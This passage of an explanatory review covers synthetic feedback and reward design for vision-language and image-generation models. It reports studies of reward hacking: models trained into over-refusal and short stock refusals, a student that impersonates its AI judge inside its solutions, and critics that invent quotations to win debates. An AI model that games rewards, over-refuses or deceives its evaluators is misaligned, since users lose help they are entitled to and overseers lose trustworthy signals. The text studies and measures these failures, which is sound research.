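Training alternates between the clue stage and the voting stage. When the civilians identify the spy at least 90% of the time and rarely answer "n/a", training moves to the clues, which makes the game harder. When the votes become too uncertain or inaccurate, training returns to the votes. On a logical reasoning test, alternating scored about two points higher than training only the clues and one point higher than training only the votes.

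Training on 2,000 computer-drawn scenes of simple objects raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over six reasoning and maths tests from 41.1 to 44.3, and training on 1,000 real-world images raised it to 44.5. Training took 127 hours on an A100 graphics processor, with no labelling cost. The comparison with labelled data is more convincing for InternVL3-8B, because the team trained both versions under the same settings. Its score rose from 34.7 to 36.5 with the game, and to 35.2 with GRPO on a labelled maths dataset.

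In the game, the spy practises describing a picture it can't see, which could teach the student to ignore images. But training on the drawn scenes raised accuracy on MMVP, a test of visual detail, from 76.8% to 79.5%, and barely changed accuracy on RealWorldQA. Playing as a civilian may offset what the student learns as the spy, because civilians have to compare the clues with the real picture.

### Self-play with majority votes

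He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, also used unlabelled images, but without a game to provide the right answers. One copy of a VLM learns to write questions about an image and another learns to answer them. For each question, the answering model makes several attempts, and its most common answer becomes the label. If $c$ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the question earns

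$$1 - |2c - 1|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions about the same image. This reward is highest when half the attempts agree. The team then kept questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75 and trained the answering model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

The most common answer can be wrong. Suppose that out of eight attempts to count the men in the boat, four answer "three", three answer "two" and one answers "one". The question earns the highest possible reward, and the incorrect answer "three" becomes the label. If the student's answers split the same way during training, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of −1.

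Judged by another model, the accuracy of the majority labels fell from 72% to 65% and then 61% over three rounds, as the questions became harder. Training can still help despite these errors, because the majority is usually more reliable than a single attempt. On the third round's questions, the original model was right 36% of the time and the final model 45%.

He and colleagues report gains on all three of the models they trained, but their averages need care because most do not match the individual scores. These are the plain averages of the seven test scores, before training and after three rounds:

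| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 51.3 |

For MiMo-VL, the paper reports a rise from 43.6 to 45.7, but the individual scores give a slight fall. Answer format may also explain much of the gains for the other two models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 32.8% to 90.5% on HallusionBench, a yes/no test where guessing should get about half right. On MMMU, He and colleagues report 23.1% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Wang and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same model. After VisPlay training it scored 38.3%, still well below Wang and colleagues' figure. The different test settings make a direct comparison unreliable, but a model could show much of this improvement just by learning to give answers in the expected form.

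Vision-Zero has the sounder reward of the two self-play methods because the spy's identity is always known. VisPlay's reward depends on the student giving the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer.

### Rewards that favour refusal

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs on imperfect rewards to measure what goes wrong. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from 2,439 example answers, then trained with GRPO on 649 clearly harmless or clearly risky requests. A second version of the GRPO data also included ambiguous requests. Much of the supervision was synthetic, since another Qwen model assigned the risk levels and wrote the reference answers.

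The team compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward depended on the request's risk label and on whether the reply contained a refusal phrase. The answer-aware reward gave less weight to that decision and added credit for sharing words with the reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also gave credit for mentioning things in the image. These were the points for the decision to refuse or answer, after weighting:

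| Request | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

The outcome-only reward encourages over-refusal, which means refusing requests the model should answer. Suppose the student is unsure about a request and estimates a probability $q$ that it is risky. Refusing earns $3q - 1.5(1-q)$ on average, and answering earns the same amount with the opposite sign, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above one third. Refusing an ambiguous request is always rewarded, even though the reference response is an answer with a brief safety note.

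This reward also ignores the content of an answer, so a vague reply to a harmless question earns the full 1.5 points if it has no refusal phrase. All three rewards subtract 0.01 points per word, and GRPO can magnify this small penalty. If half the answers in a group have 20 words, the other half have 60, and all earn the same points otherwise, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Training then favors short answers as strongly as it favors correct counts of the men in the boat.

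The answer-aware reward gives credit for content by adding $3\sqrt{s}$ points, where $s$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. A reply with a quarter of those words earns 1.5 points, more than the 1.25-point difference between answering and refusing a harmless request. But the program only matches words, so a false statement that uses the right words also gets credit.

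### How often the models exploited the rewards

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family, acted as the evaluator. It received the image, the request, its risk label, the reference answer and the reply. It counted a reply as hacking if the reply ignored the question, refused unnecessarily, fell back on a short stock refusal, or otherwise sacrificed usefulness to look safe. The reward hacking rate is the share of all replies that it labelled this way:

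$$\mathrm{RHR} = P(\text{hacking})$$

The newly rewarded failure rate looks only at replies that earned a higher reward than the reply from before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathrm{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big)$$

For example, if 20 of 100 replies involve reward hacking, the RHR is 20%. If 40 of those 100 replies earned a higher reward than before, and 12 of the 40 involve hacking, the NRFR is 30%. Hacking is then more common among the replies whose reward rose than among all replies.

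The main results below are the percentages of replies that the evaluator counted as hacking. In the last row, both the training and test data also included ambiguous requests.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, by keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Answer-aware, with ambiguous requests | 30.6 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |

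Larger models hacked the rewards less, but the answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with it had a slightly lower hacking rate than the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the outcome-only reward. The ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate under both rewards. With the outcome-only reward, the rate rose to 48.1% for the smallest model and 39.3% for the second smallest.

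The hacking rate understates how often training made replies worse. The evaluator also compared each reply with the one from before reinforcement learning, scoring both from 0 to 10. After training on the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's replies to clear requests were worse than before, three times the share that counted as hacking. The average score fell by 0.64. With the answer-aware reward, the average rose by less than half a point at every model size, but 26.4% of the largest model's replies still got worse.

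Yao and colleagues found that the NRFR was higher than the RHR for the smallest and largest models, with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't check whether the earlier reply was also hacking. For example, if the model already refused a harmless request and now refuses it in fewer words, the reward rises and the old failure counts as newly rewarded. The direct before-and-after scores are better evidence that training did harm.

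The problem also occurs outside refusals. When the team trained a model on chart questions and rewarded only the format of its answers, its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times the starting level.

### Checking the visual evidence

The evidence-aware reward produced slightly more hacking than the answer-aware reward at every model size, even though only the evidence-aware reward used information from the image. For this reward, another model listed about 19 objects, people and other details in each training image. A program gave credit when a reply mentioned them and subtracted points for content words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer.

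The likely reason is that mentioning an object is much easier than using the image. If the list includes a knife, a refusal can earn credit by adding that the image contains a knife, even if the knife is irrelevant to the request. The penalty can also lower the score of good answers, since a correct word missing from both lists counts as a hallucination.

The increases were between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points on a test of 320 requests, or about 7 to 11 replies, so any one of them could be due to chance. The result is more believable because there was an increase at all four sizes, but keyword checks may turn out to be useless more often than harmful.

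For chart questions, the team replaced the keywords with a VLM judge that decided whether the image supported the reply. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of visual information in the reward. This is plausible, but their comparison changes both the task and the checker, so it can't separate their effects. The judge was also Qwen3-VL-235B, the model later used to measure hacking, so the student may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

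They also suggest using a check of the image as a gate instead of a bonus, so an answer gets no reward unless it passes and can't collect extra points by naming more objects.

### Whether the training algorithm matters

For a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues designed a reward that practically invites exploitation. One exact sentence, an apology and refusal, earned 5 points whatever the request. A reply with only "sorry" or "cannot" in it earned 1 point, and anything else earned −1. They trained the three smaller models with GRPO and two alternatives, RLOO and DAPO:

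| Algorithm | Hacking rates across the three sizes |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. If one of four answers earns 5 and the rest earn −1, the high-scoring answer's advantage is 6 under RLOO and about 1.7 under GRPO. RLOO therefore reinforces the rare exact sentence much more strongly, which is how the team explains its higher hacking rates. DAPO sets separate limits on increases and decreases in probability, and Yao and colleagues think this protects larger models better because those models can keep their answers more varied.

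They recommend GRPO when a developer doubts the reward. But GRPO was also the slowest to learn this reward, so its lower hacking rate may be partly because it hadn't finished learning. Learning slowly would be a disadvantage with a good reward.

An AI evaluator judged what counted as hacking instead of people, and its biases may affect all of these rates. The evaluator and all the students belong to the same model family. The team deliberately made the outcome-only reward lopsided and the stress-test reward absurd, so a rate of 42.6% or 67% is not an estimate of how often ordinary VLM training goes wrong. The study is more useful for comparing rewards, and it shows a large and consistent advantage for checking an answer's content.

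### Adding a critic

A more reliable judge would be harder to exploit, but the student may become more capable than any judge available. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a way to help a weaker judge. They trained a student in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult text mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison.

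In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided eight times whether its final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the student also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, its author earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

Without the critic, the student's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to whether the answers were right. The student had learned to impersonate the judge in comments it added to its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

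With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the student's accuracy held near its peak. These are the highest accuracies on problems outside the training set:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is 45% of the gain from training with known answers. Keeping accuracy from falling later in training is probably more useful, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop.

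The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but they earned a reward only for defeating a solution, so by late training they rarely conceded that a solution was correct. With an even weaker judge, the critiques included invented quotations and the claim that the student had misread the problem. Allowing a rebuttal recovered much of the lost accuracy, though the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

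Simpler changes didn't work as well. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than showing it one, and asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. But debate takes more compute, because half of each batch trains the critic and the student takes longer to reach its peak.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate only on text, so it remains an unproven remedy for VLMs. A critic could point out that a described bench isn't in the picture, but this would help only if the judge could then see that the bench is missing. In the text experiments, the weakened judge often accepted invented quotations even though it could read the full text. A weak VLM judge may be even easier to mislead about what is in an image.

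## Synthetic feedback for models that generate images and video

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt, so the judge evaluates pictures rather than written answers about a photograph. It receives one prompt and several pictures, and decides which fits the prompt better and which looks better. For the prompt "two men in a small boat with a television", one picture might have beautiful light but only one man, while another might include everything in the prompt but show a hand with six fingers. A program can count the men, but it can't decide which picture is better overall.

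All the pictures share one prompt, so a judge can't use the prompt's wording to pick the better picture. But it can still rely on visual shortcuts, such as scoring bright colours highly, and a generator trained on those scores will learn to produce bright colours.

### GPT-4V as a judge of pictures

Developers first collected these judgements from people. ImageReward's dataset contains 137,000 choices by expert annotators, and Pick-a-Pic contains 851,000 by web users.

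Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, replaced human annotators with GPT-4V. Their dataset, VisionPrefer, starts from prompts that people had typed into an image generator. Many were full of stylistic tags (28.5% included "artstation", the name of an art website), so the team had GPT-4 rewrite them as single plain sentences and kept both versions. They then generated four images for each prompt, using a pool of four open generators.

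GPT-4V then scored every image from 1 to 5 on four aspects, with a short reason for each score:

- prompt-following
- aesthetic quality
- fidelity, meaning that things have the right shape and number of parts
- harmlessness

The average of the four scores determined the ranking. This gave 1.2 million comparisons from about 179,000 prompts. (The paper also mentions 613,000 prompts, but only the smaller number fits its 760,000 images at four per prompt.)

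GPT-4V judged each aspect in a separate request, and its answers could conflict. In one published record, the prompt asked for a toy giraffe in a ballet skirt, dancing by a river. Under prompt-following and fidelity, GPT-4V faulted the picture because the giraffe wasn't wearing a ballet skirt. Under harmlessness, it described the same giraffe as wearing a ballet skirt and dancing, apparently repeating the prompt instead of describing the picture. The mistake didn't affect the harmlessness judgment, since the picture was harmless either way.

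Tested on two human datasets, GPT-4V chose the same image as people about 70% of the time. People agreed with each other 65.3% of the time on one dataset and 78.1% on the other. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model, VP-Score, on VisionPrefer and compared it with models trained on human choices. These are the percentages of human choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Reward model | ImageReward's data | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic |
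|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPS v2, trained on HPD v2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| VP-Score, trained on VisionPrefer | 66.3 | 79.4 | 67.1 |

PickScore and HPS v2 each did best on its own dataset. VP-Score came close to the best result on all three datasets without that advantage on any of them, which is good evidence that the labels are reliable.

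The human evaluation was closer to a tie. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on either VisionPrefer or human data, and annotators compared each trained model's images with those of the model before DPO. Across three sets of prompts, the model trained on VisionPrefer won 59.0–59.4% of comparisons, and the one trained on Pick-a-Pic, a human dataset, won 58.2–59.4%. Each model generated 64 images per prompt, and a reward model picked the best three before annotators saw them, so the win rates reflect the selection as well as the training.

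The harmlessness scores had a much clearer effect. When the team gave the trained generators unsafe prompts, an automatic detector flagged 4.4% of images from the VP-Score version, compared with 21.1% for HPS v2 and 22.3% for PickScore. Without the harmlessness scores, VP-Score's rate was 20.2%.

### DPO for a diffusion model

DPO relies on the probability of each answer, which is easy to compute for text because a language model gives every token a probability. Most image generators of this period were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. It is impractical to compute the probability that such a model would produce a particular picture.

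Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, explain the usual substitute, which Wallace and colleagues had introduced. A diffusion model learns by predicting noise that the training program has added to a picture:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ the noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ the proportions of each at step $t$. The model receives $x_t$ and the prompt $c$, and predicts $\epsilon$. The substitute compares its squared error with that of the frozen copy from before training:

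$$s(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, c)\|^2$$

If $s$ is negative, the model has become better at recovering this picture from noise, which stands in for the picture having become more probable. The loss for a chosen picture $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$ is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[s(x_w) - s(x_l)]\big)$$

with $t$ picked at random each time. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.20 on both pictures, and the model in training now has 0.18 on the chosen one and 0.21 on the rejected one. Then $s$ is −0.02 and +0.01. With an invented $\beta$ of 10, the margin is 0.3 and the loss 0.554. As with text, only the gap counts, so the model can also lower the loss by getting worse at the rejected picture.

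### Ranking images with existing reward models

Karthik and colleagues used this loss with labels that cost almost nothing. They took 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated one image per prompt with each of four newer models, and scored all 232,000 images with five existing reward models. Comparing an image's five scores with those of the other three images for the same prompt gives 15 comparisons. The image's overall score $\phi$ is the share of these comparisons it wins.

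Generating the images cost about $186, and labelling them cost less than $20. The team estimates that Pick-a-Pic's 959,000 comparisons would cost $47,950 at five cents each. The saving also depends on earlier human work, since several of the reward models, including PickScore, were trained on human choices.

Their training method, RankDPO, uses the whole ranking. It adds up the loss over all pairs and gives each pair the weight

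$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\phi_i} - 2^{\phi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\tau$ is an image's rank, starting from 1. If the four images win 14, 9, 6 and 1 of their comparisons, the pair of best and worst gets about 19 times the weight of the middle pair. That is sensible, because the reward models are more likely to be wrong about two middling images.

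The team trained SDXL, an open image generator from 2023, in several ways. The first results column shows how well the images match long prompts, and the second shows an automatic score for visual quality.

| Training | Prompt-following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic's human labels | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Supervised, winning images only | 76.56 | 0.78 |
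| DPO, one reward model | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| DPO, five reward models | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, images from SDXL only | 78.40 | 0.74 |

The synthetic labels gave better results than the human ones, but the two datasets contain different images, and those in Pick-a-Pic are older and smaller. Training on random labels produced about half the gain in prompt-following that the human data did. DPO shouldn't learn any preference from random labels, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that one set of labels is better.

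The last row is relevant to Sharma and colleagues' objection that AI feedback may only be an indirect way of imitating a stronger model. When all the images came from SDXL, prompt-following improved almost as much, so most of that gain seems to come from comparing images. Visual quality hardly improved, which suggests that SDXL's earlier gain in visual quality came mostly from the newer generators.

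In a user study with 450 prompts, people preferred RankDPO's images to those of both the original SDXL and the version trained on Pick-a-Pic. RankDPO also improved Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which had already been trained with DPO on three million human preferences. Its score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 0.70 to 0.74.

### Reinforcement learning on automatic scores

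By 2025, developers were also applying GRPO to image generators. GRPO needs several different attempts at each prompt and a probability for every step, but newer generators often use flow matching, in which the starting noise completely determines the picture. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding a little fresh noise at each step:

$$x_{\mathrm{next}} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c) + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

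$\mu_\theta$ is the model's ordinary step plus a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve around $\mu_\theta$, so its probability is easy to compute and takes the place of a token's probability in GRPO. The team used 10 steps per picture in training and the usual 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast.

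Some of the rewards were simple rules. For counting, an object detector found the objects and the reward was 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four scored 0.75. For text on signs, the reward fell with the number of wrong letters. Training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on text accuracy.

The GenEval reward used the test's own detection program, and the training prompts used its templates, so the 95% score overstates the general improvement. Much of the improvement did extend to new kinds of prompts, however. After training on scenes with two to four objects, the model drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark, its score for spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though its score for textures fell slightly.

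Faster methods have followed. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports reaching Flow-GRPO's best rewards on the same model in 34 to 50 times fewer training steps. Some developers now use different rewards for different tasks, such as generating and editing images (*SenseNova-U1.5*, 2026).

### When the scores rise and the pictures get worse

Liu and colleagues also trained the model without the KL penalty for drifting from its starting point. They measured the side effects on other prompts with several automatic quality scores, two of which are shown here:

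| Reward and penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA, image quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

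Without the penalty, the GenEval model drew the right number of giraffes, but its images were much uglier. The PickScore model kept its quality scores but produced nearly identical images in a single style from different starting noise. Scores that assess one image at a time can't detect this loss of variety. The penalty prevented most of the damage while barely reducing the reward, though training took longer and some prompts still gave bad results.

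Liu and colleagues' claim of "very little reward hacking" depends on how good their four quality scores are. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested these scores on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible defect. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 66% of pairs, DeQA in 51% and an aesthetic score in 42%, where guessing would give 50%. UnifiedReward scored the clean image higher in 43% of pairs and gave both images the same score in another 46%. A model could therefore draw more malformed objects with little effect on these scores.

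Hong and colleagues trained another generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on different rewards and found that each had a recognisable effect on the images. HPS, which predicts human preference, led to garish, oversaturated pictures. Rewards for matching the prompt led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head appeared under every reward.

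### Several rewards, or a reward for clean images

Combining rewards can help because a picture that exploits one may score badly on another. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, training became more stable, but the pictures were still oversaturated and malformed. The combination doesn't reliably penalise a second pair of arms because neither reward does so on its own.

The team therefore added a reward for the missing quality, called ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that an open VLM answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic defects. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

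However, the untrained model's realism score was only 0.36. By this benchmark, training on HPS alone made pictures more realistic, despite the defects the team saw in them. Either the harm was smaller than the published examples suggest, or the benchmark misses some of it too.

### Comparisons in place of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute part of the problem to how GRPO computes advantages. Reward models tend to give similar pictures almost the same score, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. Scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.282 and 0.283 produce the same advantages (−1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41) as scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so a meaningless difference in the third decimal place affects training as much as a real one. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) independently gives the same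 explanation. In Yao and colleagues' stress test with refusals, however, the same division slowed reward hacking because the gaps between rewards were large.

In Pref-GRPO, a model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the oversaturated look they got from HPS and the unnatural darkness they got from UnifiedReward. They also report a 5.84% gain on their own benchmark, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader.

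Win rates don't entirely remove the amplification. If the judge slightly but consistently favours darker pictures, the darkest of four nearly identical images wins every comparison and gets the highest advantage. Comparing also may not be easier for a model than scoring. When Wu and colleagues tried both with GPT-4V, separate scores matched human choices more often than direct comparisons did.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of variety more directly by increasing the reward for good images that differ from the others. It also applies the drift penalty selectively. The idea, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), is that hacking often happens where the reward model is uncertain. *GARDO* reports less hacking and more variety without slower learning, but *PAST* (2026), published eight months later, still describes the problem as unresolved.

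### Rewards for video

Videos need plausible motion as well as good-looking frames, so a video model has more ways than an image model to score well without doing the task. Developers already use rewards to train large video models. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes how Seedance 1.0 learns from separate rewards for following the prompt, plausible motion and visual quality. *Wan-R1* (Liu, 2026) uses Flow-GRPO with verifiable rewards for video tasks that require reasoning.

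Reward hacking gives images a uniform look. In video, it leads to what *GraftOOD* (2026) calls motion collapse, where videos move less as training raises the reward. When the reward scores individual frames, a nearly still video has an advantage because it has fewer chances to show a distorted limb. But movement also declined with a reward meant to measure the quality of motion. Adding a reward for the amount of movement slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and more movement isn't necessarily better. *GraftOOD* instead uses example videos from outside generators, including Seedance and Kling, to guide training towards qualities that the reward misses.

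*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) found that, on the open model HunyuanVideo 1.5 with an evenly averaged reward, the drift penalty usually made videos look better but lowered reward scores. A developer who tracked only the reward would therefore have turned the penalty off. When the reward gave more weight to agreement with the prompt, visual quality and reward scores improved together more reliably, perhaps because attractive frames alone can't satisfy a prompt like "a man rows a boat".

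## Errors and biases that pass from teacher to student

A student trained on another model's output can pick up that model's faults along with its skills. It may copy false statements about images, learn a style that a related judge model scores too highly, or acquire a preference from data that never mentions that preference. If models train on synthetic data for several generations, rare kinds of content can disappear. Researchers have measured copied hallucinations directly in vision-language models. For the other problems, much of the best evidence comes from text-only models, so it is less clear how serious they are in multimodal training.

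### Copied hallucinations

The text-only GPT-4 that wrote LLaVA-Instruct made mistakes about pictures it couldn't see. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used an object detector to estimate that 28.1% of sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Using a model that scores how well a phrase matches a picture, it estimated that 36.0% of sentences contained wrong relations between objects and 33.7% contained wrong attributes. These figures are approximate because the detector and the matching model also make mistakes.

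The team then removed as many errors as it could without human help:

1. A parser extracts every object, attribute and relation from a description.
2. ChatGPT writes a question about each one.
3. Several VLMs, such as BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, answer the question from the image.
4. Another model scores how well each answer agrees with the description, from 0 to 1. If the average is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the claim and tidies the sentence.

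Suppose a description of a park mentions traffic lights, and the answers from three VLMs get agreement scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so the method removes the traffic lights from the description. RLAIF-V also checks answers claim by claim, but it uses the results to rank the answers, while this method corrects the training text.

To see how much the errors mattered, Yu and colleagues tuned two VLMs on the original text and on the cleaned text, then had them describe 500 new images. The table gives the percentage of sentences that mention a missing object:

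| Training text | In the training text | In MiniGPT-4's descriptions | In mPLUG-Owl's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 28.1 | 35.0 | 32.6 |
| Cleaned | 8.3 | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Cleaned, with added scenes | – | 16.6 | 19.3 |

This is good evidence that students copy hallucinations, because the first two versions of the data differ mainly in the deleted claims. But the error rate in the training text fell by 70%, while MiniGPT-4's fell by 44% and mPLUG-Owl's by 32%. Much of the students' hallucination must have had another source, such as the language model's learned associations between things that usually appear together.

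MiniGPT-4 also helped clean the text it was later trained on. It improved more than mPLUG-Owl, even though this cleaning could have preserved errors it was already prone to make. Perhaps the cleaning also removed true details that MiniGPT-4 couldn't perceive, which would reduce the confident guessing that Sun and colleagues described.

The added scenes in the last row address those expectations. If cars nearly always appear with roads in the training data, a student may mention a car whenever it detects a road. The team therefore inserted often-invented objects into pictures where they are plausible but rare. In most cases, its score for choosing a scene reduces to

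$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is how often something in the scene appears with the invented object, and $m$ is how often it appears with that object's usual companion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cows appear with roads 200 times but with cars only 10 times. Their score is 20. A sofa that appears with a road once and with cars 5 times scores 0.2. The program would therefore add a car to a picture of cows and leave the living room alone.

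A student can also inherit a bias from text that contains no false statements. *Vision-Flan* (2024) reports that as the amount of GPT-4-written training data grew, a VLM became more likely to answer "yes" when asked about objects that weren't in the image. A likely reason is that generated conversations mostly discuss things that are present, so "no" is rarely the right answer. Checking the text for false claims wouldn't fix this. *Vision-Flan* recommends using only a small amount of GPT-4-written data. Adding more questions whose correct answer is "no" might also help.

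Another approach is to prevent errors when the text is written. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, restricted generated questions and answers to the content of the image. They found that their instruction set significantly reduced hallucination in the student and improved its visual recognition, compared with other sets made from the same source data. Under this restriction, a model that works only from captions can't ask about anything the captions leave out.

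### When the checker misses the same things

Cross-checking works best when the models make different mistakes. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) compares MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, which have similar image encoders and language models but were trained on different data, especially during instruction tuning. The objects they hallucinated differed considerably, including in pictures of kitchens. Checking one such model's output against the other's therefore has a fair chance of catching a false claim.

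Suppose a teacher adds a false object to 10% of its descriptions, and a checker accepts 10% of false claims. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's, 1% of the descriptions keep a false object. But a checker trained on data similar to the teacher's might be biased toward the same objects and accept 60% of this teacher's errors, leaving a false object in 6% of the descriptions. Both checkers could have the same accuracy on a general benchmark, so developers need to test a checker on the teacher's actual mistakes.

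Related teacher and checker models, such as the two Gemma models in AMALIA-VL's pipeline, may well share blind spots. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* warns that poorly calibrated filtering can keep fluent examples that the source doesn't support. These examples are particularly troublesome because developers may examine them less carefully once they have passed a quality check.

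Adding checkers helps less if they are related. In Yu and colleagues' scheme, agreement scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.57, so the claim stays even if the first two checkers make the same mistake and the third is right. Choosing models from different developers reduces this risk but can't remove it. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* attributes some invented objects to how often they appear in the training data of both models, and most VLMs learn from similar web images in which kitchens nearly always have the same contents.

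### Judges that favour related students

A judge that favours long answers or its own style may also favour a student trained on its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with text-only tasks in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three teachers then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers to new requests.

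For each student in a pair, let $a$ be the win rate it gets from its own teacher and $b$ the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher. The preference leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

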